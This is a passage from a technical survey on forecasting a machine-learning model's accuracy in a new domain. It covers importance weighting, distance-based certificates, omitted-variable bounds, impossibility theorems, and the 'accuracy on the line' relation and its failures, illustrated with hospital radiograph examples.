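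If the source hospital never treated patients with implants, weighting would be impossible, because the weight for those patients would require dividing by zero and there would be no errors to reweight. The forecaster would know that the model is right on 95% of the target patients without implants, but would know nothing about its accuracy on the other half, so the target accuracy could be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%. Importance weighting therefore needs a second assumption, called overlap, that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source.

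Images and text have no short list of features from which to calculate the weights. One option is to train a domain classifier that outputs the probability that an input comes from the target. With equally large samples from both domains, an input with a 98% probability has a weight of 0.98/0.02 = 49. Errors in these probabilities carry over to the weights and matter most where the domains barely overlap. If the domain classifier is almost always right, a few source examples will have enormous weights and the effective sample size will be tiny.

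*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) surveys 25 published bounds on target error. Twenty-two contain a term that a forecaster cannot estimate without target labels, usually some version of λ. None of the papers that introduced the bounds had calculated the value of a complete one.

Breitholtz and Johansson then adapted four bounds to neural networks and tested them on handwritten digits and X-rays, in tasks where both covariate shift and overlap held. At first, all four gave limits above 100% error. Much of the looseness came from evaluating the networks on their own training examples, which requires a large allowance for overfitting, as it does in the classical bounds for ordinary test scores. Some of the limits became informative when they set aside part of the training data to fix a starting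 point for the network and made the allowance depend only on how far the weights moved afterwards. The tightest bound that a forecaster could calculate in full was a simple extension of importance weighting.

A forecaster with a fresh labelled test set from the source doesn't need the allowance for overfitting, but the weights still affect sampling error. Breitholtz and Johansson note that the main assumption, covariate shift, can't be verified statistically. Unlabelled images from hospital B can show that it has more patients with implants, but not whether its doctors would diagnose the same image in the same way as doctors at the source hospital. There are proofs that every method needs assumptions of this kind.

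### Certificates for every shift up to a chosen size

A third approach makes no assumption about what kind of shift occurs, only about how large it is. The forecaster picks a distance r and calculates the highest error rate that the model could have in any domain within that distance of the source. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, worked this out for the Hellinger distance H. For two domains with probabilities p and q for each combination z of input and label,

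H² = 1 − Σ √( p(z) · q(z) )

where the sum runs over all combinations (and becomes an integral for continuous inputs). H is 0 if the domains are identical and 1 if no combination can occur in both. As z includes the label, the distance also counts changes in the correct answers, so the certificate covers concept shift as well.

If ε is the source error and s stands for r²(2 − r²), the limit on the target error is

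ε + 2(1 − r²) · √( s · ε(1 − ε) ) + s(1 − 2ε)

This holds as long as r² is at most 1 − √ε. For a model with a 5% source error, the limits are:

| Chosen distance r | Highest possible target error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 12.9% |
| 0.2 | 23.8% |
| 0.3 | 36.9% |
| 0.4 | 51.4% |

The formula needs only the source error, so it works for a model of any size, including one the forecaster can use but not inspect. Weber and colleagues applied it to a large image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. After allowing for sampling error, they obtained limits well below 100%. They say nobody had done this before at that scale.

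The limits rise quickly because they cover the worst case. At a distance of 0.2, the worst domain is one where the kinds of case the model already gets wrong have become nearly five times as common. Real changes are rarely so concentrated on those cases. In the implant example, where the distance is about 0.48, the certificate allows an error rate of 63%, although the true rate is 17.5%. Weber and colleagues also generated 100,000 random changes in the frequency of the categories for two datasets, and found that the certificates were valid but the actual errors were well below the certified limits.

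A model that relies on a shortcut, however, can have an error rate as high as the limit allows. Weber and colleagues tested a classifier that sorted handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). In the training images, the low digits were green and the high ones red, so it learned to sort them by colour. They mixed in digits with the colours swapped, which the classifier got wrong. If it makes no errors on the training colours, the formula gives a limit equal to the share of swapped digits. A domain with 10% swapped digits is at a distance of 0.23 from the training domain, and both the limit and the true error rate are 10%.

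The person who wants the forecast must choose r. Under covariate shift, one could in principle estimate the distance from unlabelled inputs, but Weber and colleagues consider this largely an open problem for realistic data. Background knowledge can at least rule out values that are too small. In the pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues, the difference in prevalence alone (1.2% against 34.2%) puts the NIH and Mount Sinai at least 0.36 apart, and at that distance the limit on the target error of a classifier with a 5% source error is about 46%. Someone confident that only the prevalence had changed could do without the certificate and instead weight the model's error rates for sick and healthy patients at the first hospital by the proportions of those patients at the second.

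### Variables that the representation leaves out

Importance weighting works only if the weights account for everything that differs between the domains and affects the model's errors. This condition is hard to meet for text. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a program must turn text into a list of numbers, called a representation, before it can calculate weights. This inevitably loses some information. Other relevant facts, such as who wrote a text or who labelled it, may not be in the text. If such omitted variables differ between the domains, the weighted estimate is biased, and more data won't correct the bias.

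Their bound on this bias extends a result by Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, which economists and others can use to judge how far unmeasured factors might distort an estimate of cause and effect. The model's loss is a number that measures how bad its answer is, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, in which case the average loss is the error rate. The bound is

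| estimated target loss − true target loss | ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

A forecaster can estimate two of the factors from the available data:

- σ is the typical error (the root mean square) when one predicts the loss on a source example from its representation. If the representation already predicts the loss well, there is little left for omitted variables to explain.
- ν is the root mean square of the importance weights, so ν² is the same mean squared weight that determines the effective sample size.

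The other three depend on the omitted variables:

- C_Y measures how much they affect the loss. Its square is the share of the remaining variation in the loss that they would explain, so it can't exceed 1.
- C_D measures how much they differ between the domains. Its square is the proportion by which the mean squared weight would grow if the weights took them into account. It has no upper limit.
- ρ is the correlation between the change that the omitted variables would make to the predicted loss and the change they would make to the weight. The preprint's definition prints the square of this correlation, but the bound requires the correlation itself, as in Chernozhukov and colleagues, since squaring it could make the limit too low.

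The correlation matters because an omitted variable can strongly affect both the loss and the weights without causing any bias. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example in which the variable is equally likely to be positive or negative, and one of the two quantities depends on its square while the other depends on the variable itself. The variable explains everything left unexplained in both, but its two effects are uncorrelated, so the bias is zero.

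In the implant example, suppose the representation doesn't record whether a patient has an implant. The two domains then look identical, so every weight is 1 and ν is 1. The estimated target error is the source error, 5.25%, which makes σ = √(0.0525 × 0.9475) ≈ 0.223. Few source patients have an implant, so it explains only about 1.2% of the variation in the errors, and C_Y is about 0.1115. Taking the implant into account would raise the mean squared weight from 1 to 25.25, so C_D is √24.25, or about 4.925. ρ is 1 because the error rate and the weight both depend only on the implant and are both higher for patients who have one. The product is 0.1225, which equals the gap between the estimated error of 5.25% and the true error of 17.5%.

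A variable that hardly matters in the source can thus cause a large bias if it becomes common in the target. We could calculate the factors ρ, C_Y and C_D here only because we knew about the implant. We couldn't calculate them in a real forecast, because they compare the actual predictions and weights with those that a complete set of variables would give, and nobody has that set.

A forecaster can consider how strong the omitted variables would plausibly be. Lin and colleagues suggest removing some known features from the representation and calculating the three factors for those features, or comparing the representation with a richer one. This gives a realistic scale, but it assumes that the unmeasured variables are no more important than the ones used for comparison.

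Lin and colleagues tested the approach on OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1. The source was MATH, a set of competition problems that they expected the model to have seen in training. The targets were two sets of altered MATH problems. The changes in the simple set left the reasoning behind the solution intact, while those in the hard set required different reasoning. A standard method that combines importance weights with predictions of the loss overestimated the model's performance on both sets, especially the hard one. As Lin and colleagues assumed stronger omitted variables, the worst-case limit eventually reached the model's true performance.

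However, they used the target labels to find that point. The experiment shows that omitted variables of some strength could explain the forecast's error, but it doesn't show that anyone would have chosen the right strength beforehand.

The labels did allow them to compare representations. For the hard set, the omitted variables were weakest when GPT-4.1 supplied the representation. The weights computed from that representation showed that the hard problems differed from the originals, whereas most of the older language models and word lists they tried gave a mean squared weight close to 1, as if the two sets were nearly the same. A forecaster who has only one representation therefore can't conclude from a mean squared weight near 1 that the domains are similar, because the representation may miss what separates them.

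Lin and colleagues also trained small models to minimise the worst-case limit instead of the standard estimate. On Amazon reviews with artificial labels, where they had removed the features and knew all the factors, this helped more when the omitted variables were stronger. On two real datasets, they had to try a range of values for the product ρ·C_Y·C_D. On both, performance in the target domain improved as the assumed value rose from zero, then got worse once the value became too pessimistic.

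The best value was about 0.8 for sentences that readers had rated for positivity, where the source and target differed in what the writers intended. It was about 0.06 for detecting hate speech on the social network Gab after training on Reddit comments. A forecaster who used one dataset's value for the other would have been wrong by a factor of 13.

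## What cannot be inferred without assumptions about the shift

Every bound in the previous section depends on an assumption such as a small joint error, covariate shift or a limit on the strength of omitted variables. Source labels and unlabelled target inputs are not enough to confirm these assumptions. Several theorems prove that guarantees for a new domain need assumptions of this kind, and most of them follow from one short argument.

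### Two worlds that look the same

In the earlier example, hospital A never treats patients with a certain implant, while half the patients at hospital B have one. The forecaster has all of A's labelled radiographs, as many unlabelled radiographs from B as they like, and the model.

Suppose two hypothetical versions of hospital B receive exactly the same radiographs. The correct answers are the same in both versions for patients without implants but opposite for patients with implants, so that any implant patient who has pneumonia in one version does not have it in the other.

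The forecaster has the same information in both worlds, so any calculation gives the same forecast in both. But on each radiograph with an implant, the model is right in exactly one of the two worlds, so its error rates on these patients add up to 100%. If it is wrong on 10% of them in one world, it is wrong on 90% in the other. With 95% accuracy on everyone else, its overall accuracy is 92.5% in one world and 52.5% in the other, so any single forecast is off by at least 20 percentage points in one of them.

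A better model doesn't help, because every two-way classifier is wrong on at least half of the implant patients in one of the worlds. If the task has more than two possible answers, a model can be wrong about the same input in both worlds, and its error rates in the two worlds add up to at least one. For a language model, they can add up to less than one, since a grader might accept the same response in both.

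Assuming covariate shift does not rule out either world. The assumption requires an image that occurs at both hospitals to have the same correct answer at both, but no image with the implant occurs at A. The argument does not apply to an ordinary held-out score, because its labelled examples come from the domain being measured. If the model's source accuracy differed between two worlds, the test results would tend to differ too.

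### Covariate shift cannot replace the other assumptions

The bound based on the distance between domains is useful only if both the distance d and the joint error λ are small. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition for any method that learns from labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs.

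Their example for a small distance uses the whole numbers from 0 to 99. The source contains the 50 odd numbers, all with the correct answer 0, and the target contains the 50 even numbers, all with the correct answer 1. The models are threshold rules, which answer 1 below some threshold and 0 from there on. Covariate shift holds because each number has only one correct answer. Two threshold rules disagree on the numbers between their thresholds, and the counts of even and odd numbers in any such stretch differ by at most one, so ½·d is 1/50, or 0.02. Yet every rule that is perfect on the source is wrong on at least 98% of the target. The joint error λ is 0.98, which accounts for nearly all of the failure.

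A small joint error λ does not determine which rule will work in the new domain. In the pictures of stars and moons, shape and location always agreed during training. In new pictures where they disagree, the correct answer could follow either one, and whichever it follows, that rule is perfect in both domains and λ is zero. The training pictures and the unlabeled new pictures fit both possibilities equally well. People know that shape counts here from the meaning of the words "star" and "moon", not from the data.

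*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) states the two theorems exactly. For any learning method and any sample sizes, there is a way of assigning the correct answers that satisfies covariate shift and the other condition, but for which the learned model has a probability of at least ½ of doing about as badly as guessing or worse, with a target error of at least ½. Both values of ½ follow from the two-worlds argument. The error rates in the two worlds add up to one, so whatever sample the learner draws, its error is at least ½ in one of them. One of the two worlds must therefore be the one with an error of at least ½ at least half of the time.

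The theorems require only mild conditions on the class of models. The theorem about small distances holds whenever the VC dimension is finite and there are infinitely many possible inputs. Redko and colleagues conclude that assuming covariate shift can't replace assuming a small distance or a small joint error, and that it is redundant when both the distance and the joint error are small.

Importance weighting can also make performance worse. In another of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct label is 1 for inputs up to 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. The best threshold rule for the source predicts 1 up to 0.7 and 0 above that, so it is wrong only above 0.9. All the target inputs are above 0.9, so the rule gets every one of them wrong.

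- If the correct answers there are the same as in the source, the ordinary model is wrong on every target input. A model trained on weighted examples is always right.
- If the correct answers there are reversed, the ordinary model is always right and the weighted one always wrong.

Nothing in the source data or the unlabelled target inputs distinguishes these cases. Someone who used the weights to forecast the ordinary model's target error would predict 100% in both, but the true error is 0% in one of them.

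### Overlap may require enormous samples

The example with odd and even numbers has no overlap, since no target input occurs in the source. Giving each even number a tiny probability in the source, along with its correct answer, would restore overlap. This would make little practical difference, because a sample of ordinary size would probably contain no even numbers.

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, examined how much data a learner needs under much more favourable conditions. Covariate shift holds, and every target input is at least half as probable in the source as in the target, so no importance weight exceeds 2. The class contains only two models, "always yes" and "always no", and one of them is perfect in the target. The distance d is zero. A single labelled example from the target would reveal which model to use. Without one, no method can succeed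 if

source examples + unlabelled target inputs < √( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N )

where N is the number of possible inputs, ε the error rate one is willing to accept, and δ the accepted risk of exceeding it.

There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the learner needs at least 870 trillion examples.

An example that meets all these conditions shows why. Suppose half of all possible images are labeled "yes" and half "no", without any pattern. The source draws from all of them, while the target draws only from the "yes" images or only from the "no" images. The learner can tell which only if an image in the target sample also appears, with its label, in the source sample. This overlap is very unlikely unless the samples are huge, so the learner can't estimate the importance weights, even though they exist and are small.

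Similar real images usually have the same correct answer, and assuming this can restore a guarantee. Redko and colleagues report such a result for the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new input the answer of the most similar labelled example. Suppose there are two features on a scale from 0 to 1, inputs with different answers are at least 0.1 apart, and every region is at least half as probable in the source as in the target. The formula then guarantees a target error of at most 10%, with 90% probability, from 1.4 trillion labelled source examples and no target data. That many examples is surely far more than necessary. But Ben-David and Urner proved that even with this assumption, the minimum sample size grows exponentially with the number of features.

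Ben-David and Urner also found settings in which most of the large sample can consist of unlabelled target inputs, which are often much cheaper than labels. Sometimes, no amount of source data can replace these inputs. Redko and colleagues describe a case with three possible inputs on a line, at −1, 0 and 1, whose correct answers are "yes", "no" and "yes". A linear rule divides the line only once, so it can get at most two of the three right. A rule that is right at 0 and 1 is 100% accurate if the target contains only those two inputs, but 50% accurate if the target contains only −1 and 0 in equal numbers. A forecaster can't work out which figure applies from the source labels, even though they cover all three inputs, but could do so from a handful of unlabelled target inputs.

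### When the data determine a model's accuracy

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that predicting a fixed model's accuracy in a new domain is, in general, no easier than learning the domain's label rule, P(Y|X). They assume that the forecaster knows the source distribution perfectly, including its labels, and knows exactly how often each input occurs in the target. Even then, a method that must work for every model can determine target accuracy only if the target's P(Y|X) is identifiable, meaning that this information and the assumptions about the shift leave just one possibility for it.

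If only one label rule is possible, we can calculate any model's accuracy from it. If two rules, A and B, are possible, they differ on some inputs, and we can build a model that answers "no" wherever A makes "yes" more likely than B does, and "yes" wherever A makes it less likely. This model has a higher error rate under A than under B. We can't tell from the available information which rule is correct, so we can't determine the model's error rate.

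No single method can work for every kind of shift. Suppose half the patients at hospital A are ill, and a certain shadow appears on the radiographs of 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. At hospital B, 68% of radiographs show the shadow, compared with 50% at A. At least two kinds of shift could explain this. Under label shift, the shadow is as common as before among ill patients and among healthy ones, so the share of patients who are ill must have risen to 80%, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Under covariate shift, the chance of illness is still 80% for a patient with the shadow and 20% for one without, so 60.8% of patients are ill.

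| Out of 1,000 patients at hospital B | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow, ill | 640 | 544 |
| Shadow, healthy | 40 | 136 |
| No shadow, ill | 160 | 64 |
| No shadow, healthy | 160 | 256 |

In both cases, the forecaster sees 680 radiographs with the shadow and 320 without. A model that always answers "ill" is 80% accurate under label shift and 60.8% accurate under covariate shift. More unlabelled radiographs from B would not help to determine which shift has occurred. A few labels would help, because half of the patients without the shadow are ill under label shift, compared with a fifth under covariate shift.

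A model that answers "ill" exactly when it sees the shadow is 80% accurate under both assumptions, so not every model is affected. Garg and colleagues state that the two estimates differ for every classifier in their version of this example, but this conclusion depends on a sign error in the derivation. A particular model can thus have the same accuracy under several label rules, although this can't be true of all models at once. The model's accuracy at hospital B could still differ from 80%, because the hospital might have changed in some third way, for example by adopting a new definition of the illness.

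### Representations and regimes

Source data alone, even in unlimited amounts, can't ensure that a model learns to represent its inputs in a way that carries over to every domain. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) shows this by comparing a representation chosen from the source with a constant one, which turns every input into the same numbers, so a model using it always gives the same answer. For every target domain outside the source's support where the chosen representation does better than the constant one, there are many where it does worse.

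For a representation to transfer across domains, a single model using it must be able to do well in all of them, and any value the representation can take in one domain must be possible in the others. The second condition is not enough by itself. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the features have the same distribution in both domains and the source error is small, but the model can still fail in the target domain because the features that go with each label have changed.

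Both of Ruan and colleagues' conditions concern the target domain, so meeting them requires some knowledge of it, though not necessarily from target labels. A photograph and a sketch of a dog tend to have similar captions, so training a network to match images with captions can remove much of the difference between how it represents photographs and sketches while keeping what identifies the dog. Ruan and colleagues trained representations this way and got the best results at the time on DomainBed, a collection of tests for generalising to new domains. This approach depends on captions preserving the information the task needs, which is plausible for recognising dogs but less so for detecting a faint shadow on a lung.

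The two-worlds argument also applies to changes over time. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, considers an environment that switches between a calm and a crisis regime. If the training data come only from calm periods, they are compatible with two kinds of crisis. Every learner must do worse than the best possible model in one of the two, by an amount proportional to the probability of a crisis and to the distance between the regimes. More calm data doesn't reduce this amount. For example, if 10% of future cases come from a crisis and the correct answers in the two possible crises are opposite, crisis cases add at least five percentage points to the overall error rate in one of them. Once the training data include crises, the unavoidable loss shrinks as the data grow.

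Even when calm and crisis periods are both familiar, the forecaster has to know how often each will occur. Poudel tested this on ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025, using models that predicted whether prices would rise or fall the next day. An estimate of the change in error that used the actual future share of crises had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the true change. Much of that correlation is built in, because the share of crises enters both the estimate and the true change. An estimate based on the training period alone had a correlation of 0.08, indistinguishable from zero, even though a classifier could tell calm days from crisis days almost perfectly.

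### How much the theorems rule out

These results are about the worst case. Every learning method fails for some assignment of correct answers, but it may not fail for most assignments, or for the one at a real hospital. Similarly, when Ruan and colleagues say that "many" domains are bad, they are counting possible domains, not estimating how often those domains occur.

The argument requires that the source does not cover the target, which *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) calls typical of modern problems with many features. But the world in which the model does badly also has to be realistic. If every assignment of answers to uncovered inputs were equally likely, all models would average 50% accuracy on them in a two-way task. Ben-David and colleagues themselves say that learning from one domain for use in another clearly works in practice, which they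 attribute to some similarity between the domains.

The theorems do not show how often harmful worlds occur, so they do not support the conclusion that such worlds are rare in general. Shortcuts like the metal token in the pneumonia study do occur. How often they occur is an empirical question, and the frequency may differ between medical images, product reviews and requests to a language model.

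A forecaster who can't rule out a possibility can still judge how likely it is. Suppose someone familiar with hospital B is 90% sure that only the prevalence of the illness has changed, and gives covariate shift the other 10%. The expected accuracy of the model that always answers "ill" is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60.8%, or about 78%. This is a reasonable forecast, but not a guarantee. The 90% comes from knowledge of the hospital and could not have been worked out from unlabelled data, however much was available.

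Garg and colleagues note that a forecasting method's assumptions may be unstated. One way to identify them is to describe a hypothetical target domain that would have produced the same evidence but a very different accuracy. If people who know the real domain can explain why it is not like the hypothetical one, their explanation is the assumption the forecast depends on.

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) points out that guarantees can be informative under suitable assumptions. Ben-David and colleagues want such an assumption to be precise, strong enough to prove a guarantee, and simple enough for an expert in the field to judge whether it holds. They thought very few of the assumptions in use in 2010 met all three requirements. Covariate shift, for example, assumes that two hospitals would diagnose the same image in the same way. A radiologist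 can judge whether that is true, but the assumption alone is too weak to prove a useful guarantee. Assuming both a small joint error and a small distance between the two domains is enough to prove a bound, but it is hard to see how a radiologist could judge the joint error of a class of neural networks.

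## Extrapolating from models and domains already tested

A forecaster who can't defend any assumption about how two domains differ may still have past results to extrapolate from. Other models may already have scores in the target domain, or the same model may have scores in several other domains. Extrapolating from such scores has worked very well for some image tasks, but it also assumes that the new case resembles the old ones.

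### Fitting a line through other models

Suppose hospital B has already tested twenty classifiers that learned from hospital A's data, and someone wants to know how a new classifier trained at A would do there. A common shortcut has four steps:

1. For each older model, take its accuracy on held-out examples from A and its accuracy on labelled examples from B.
2. Plot each model as a point, with its accuracy at A on the horizontal axis and its accuracy at B on the vertical axis.
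3. Fit a straight line through the points.
4. Measure the new model's accuracy at A and read its accuracy at B off the line.

*Accuracy on the Line* made such plots for more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. It applied the probit transform to both axes, because a straight line on the ordinary scale would eventually pass 100%. The transform replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2.

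For example, suppose that models with 80% accuracy on domain A score 60% on domain B, and models with 95% on A score 80% on B. On the probit scale these are the points (0.84, 0.25) and (1.64, 0.84), and the line through them has a slope of about 0.73. A new model with 98% on A has a probit value of 2.05. The line gives 1.14 on B, or about 87% accuracy. A line through the raw accuracies would have given 84%.

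The table shows how well a straight line fit the models' scores in several of the study's comparisons. R² is the share of the variation in the models' target scores that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories.

| Source | Target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
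| ImageNet | New photographs collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Most models did worse in the target than in the source, but the size of the drop was predictable. Bounds based on the distance between domains can't predict it, because they only limit how far apart the two accuracies can be. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more source data moved it along the line relating source and target accuracy.

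A simple case shows why a line might appear. Take two equally common classes whose features scatter around the centres μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier that weights the features by a vector θ of length 1 has a probit accuracy of θ·μ/σ. In the target, the centre μ moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. The classifier's probit accuracy is then

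(α/γ) · (θ·μ/σ) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ)

The first term is the source probit accuracy multiplied by α/γ, which is the same for every model, so this term produces a straight line. The second term scatters the models around the line, but a random direction in a space with many features is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so this scatter is small. With 100,000 features, θ·Δ is smaller than 0.009 with at least 95% probability, although it could be as large as 1. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy in the source should therefore get about 87.5% in the target.

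This argument requires the shift to be unrelated to what the models have learned. When a shortcut reverses in the new domain, the shift affects a feature that many of the models rely on, and the second term may no longer be small.

### What the line requires

Every point on the plot includes a target score, so somebody must have labelled examples from the target domain. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) points out that the relation alone therefore doesn't help to estimate a model's target accuracy without such labels, and uses agreement between models instead. A forecaster who has the labelled examples could run the new model on them directly, so the line is more useful when hospital B has published its scores but can't share its patients' data.

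If nobody has tested any model at B, the forecaster can only use the line from another hospital, C. But lines for different targets have different slopes and heights. A model with 95% accuracy at A might get 80% at B and 60% at C, and A's data don't determine either figure.

It is also hard to judge by eye whether two targets are similar enough to share a line. *Accuracy on the Line* compared two kinds of random noise added to the CIFAR-10 photographs. R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the photographs, but only 0.44 when it was independent from pixel to pixel.

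The new model also has to resemble the older ones. On the wildlife photographs, models pre-trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, though both followed the same line on the satellite images. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 photographs without further training followed another line, with a smaller drop between source and target. Someone who fits a line to today's models may therefore misjudge a model with a new kind of pre-training.

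### Where the line weakens or reverses

The tumour-detection data mentioned earlier, where the target is a hospital not used in training, were an exception even in the original study. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each kind of model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

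Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked at the same data more closely. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each with ten further seeds and one to ten passes through the training data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly all ten networks, more passes raised accuracy slightly in the source and lowered it at the new hospital.

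Teney and colleagues also trained thousands of last layers with a method that pushes models to rely on different features. Across the wider range of accuracies these models covered, accuracy at the new hospital clearly rose with source accuracy at first, then fell. But when they plotted only the ordinary models with ten passes, combining all ten networks, the downward trend disappeared. An earlier study of the same data had found no downward trend, probably because it sampled too narrow a range of models.

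Teney and colleagues found the same reversal, to varying degrees, in four of five datasets other than the tumour slides. In two of these, a developer who stopped training when the source score peaked would have missed the version that did best in the target. The same problem arose with the shortcut that was right 95% of the time in the source, where choosing the model with the highest held-out score meant choosing the worse one.

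Mislabelled training data can also reverse the slope of the line. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to sort coloured handwritten digits into low and high, with a colour that tended to match the label. They corrupted some of the training labels and trained until the networks reproduced every label, including the wrong ones. When few labels were wrong, networks that did better in the source also did better on new digits whose colour was less informative, but when many were wrong, they did worse.

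A wrong label contradicts the useful features, so a network can only memorise it by using irrelevant ones. Its answers then change when those irrelevant features shift. More data can make this worse because it brings more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, larger noisy training sets raised accuracy in the source domain but lowered it in the target domain.

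Sanyal and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had linked the type of object to the region of the world.

- With clean labels, source and target accuracy rose together.
- With labels corrupted at a probability of 0.5, they moved in opposite directions among networks that had memorised the training set.
- Among networks that had not fully memorised the corrupted labels, for instance because training stopped early, they still rose together, though less closely than with clean labels.

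A corruption rate of 0.5 is far higher than most developers would tolerate, so the experiment shows that a reversal can happen but not how often. A forecaster can still check whether a model has memorised its training labels and estimate how many of those labels are wrong. Clean labels wouldn't rule out a reversal, though, because Teney and colleagues found reversals without adding any wrong labels.

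A line can also fit well for a reason unrelated to prediction. *Data Curation Matters* (Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues, 2025) trained models on Californian census data to predict whether a worker earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested them on four other states and Puerto Rico. It trained 934 configurations on the original tables. It then turned each row into a sentence, used a language model to convert the sentence into 4,096 numbers (an embedding), and trained the same configurations on those numbers.

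Many of the models trained on embeddings collapsed, giving the same answer for everyone. The accuracy of such a model is the share of people for whom that answer is right, so all models that collapse to the same answer land on the same point of the plot. In one comparison between California and Puerto Rico, 61.58% of the configurations collapsed. Their identical points made R² much higher than for the models trained on tables, even though the points for the other models were far from forming a line. Because most workers in Puerto Rico earned less than $50,000, the collapsed models seemed to be among the most accurate there.

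Mattioli and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the problem, so the study doesn't show how common it is. But the cases are enough to establish that checking R² can't replace looking at the plot and at the models' actual answers. The researchers also found that when a line fit well for models trained on tables, it did not guarantee a good fit for the same configurations trained on embeddings.

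### Averages that hide failing groups

A line that correctly predicts average accuracy in the target may still rank models wrongly for many of the people there. Suppose model 1 is 80% accurate in the source and model 2 is 90% accurate. In the target, three quarters of patients belong to a group on which model 1 is 82% accurate and model 2 is 80% accurate. On the remaining quarter, model 1 is 50% accurate and model 2 is 80% accurate. Model 2 is more accurate overall (80% versus 74%), as its source accuracy would suggest, but it is less accurate on the group that contains three quarters of the patients.

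Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in standard test collections. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per collection and recorded which target examples each model got right. Using an algorithm, they searched for a subset of those examples, of a given size, on which accuracy was as negatively correlated as possible with source accuracy. They used some of the models to find the subset and others to check it.

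The largest effect was in chest X-rays, where 1,800 models had to say whether an image showed any abnormality. Over all 71,433 target images, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of those images, or 77%, it was −0.60. The size of the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower varied widely:

- about half of a collection of online comments, where the task was to detect toxic ones
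- 40% and 25% of the tumour images from two hospitals
- 30% of a collection of everyday photographs
- 25% of the photographs from a wildlife camera
- 6% of a collection of sketches

The reversals held up on models not used in the search, and even on models of a different architecture, although the correlation changed in strength. This suggests that the search algorithm didn't find them by luck. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the subsets with reversals don't simply consist of difficult cases. In the X-ray data, models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or with an enlarged central chest.

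The subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower ranged in size from 6 to 75 percent of the new data. On these subsets, models with higher source scores tended to do somewhat worse, but the top model need not come last and may still get most of the subset right. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, puts this more strongly, quoting Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6 to 75 percent of the new data.

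A forecaster could not have found these subsets beforehand, because the search uses the target labels. Salaudeen and colleagues also tried picking the target images least like the source images, which needs no labels, but this often left the correlation positive and never uncovered the reversals. For models that had learned to match images with text and had no training on the task itself, accuracy in the source was positively correlated with accuracy on the selected subsets, at between 0.62 and 1.00. This doesn't show that these models avoid shortcuts, since the source and target were either equally new to them or both already in their training data.

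### Domains as the sample

The other kind of record comes from a single model in several domains. If a classifier has averaged 95% at five hospitals, it seems natural to expect about 95% at the sixth. We can make this precise by treating the domains tested so far (here, hospitals) and those still to come as independent draws from a population of domains. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) traces the first analysis of this setting to a 2011 paper by Blanchard and colleagues.

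Hoeffding's inequality then applies with domains in place of examples, because it holds for any independent quantities between 0 and 1, including accuracies. With five domains and 95% confidence, the earlier formula gives a margin of √(3.69/10), or about 61 percentage points, around the average accuracy. With 100 domains, the margin is about 14 points. It does not depend on the number of examples in each domain. Someone who treated 10,000 radiographs from each of five hospitals as 50,000 independent examples would calculate a margin of 0.6 points, which is a hundred times too small.

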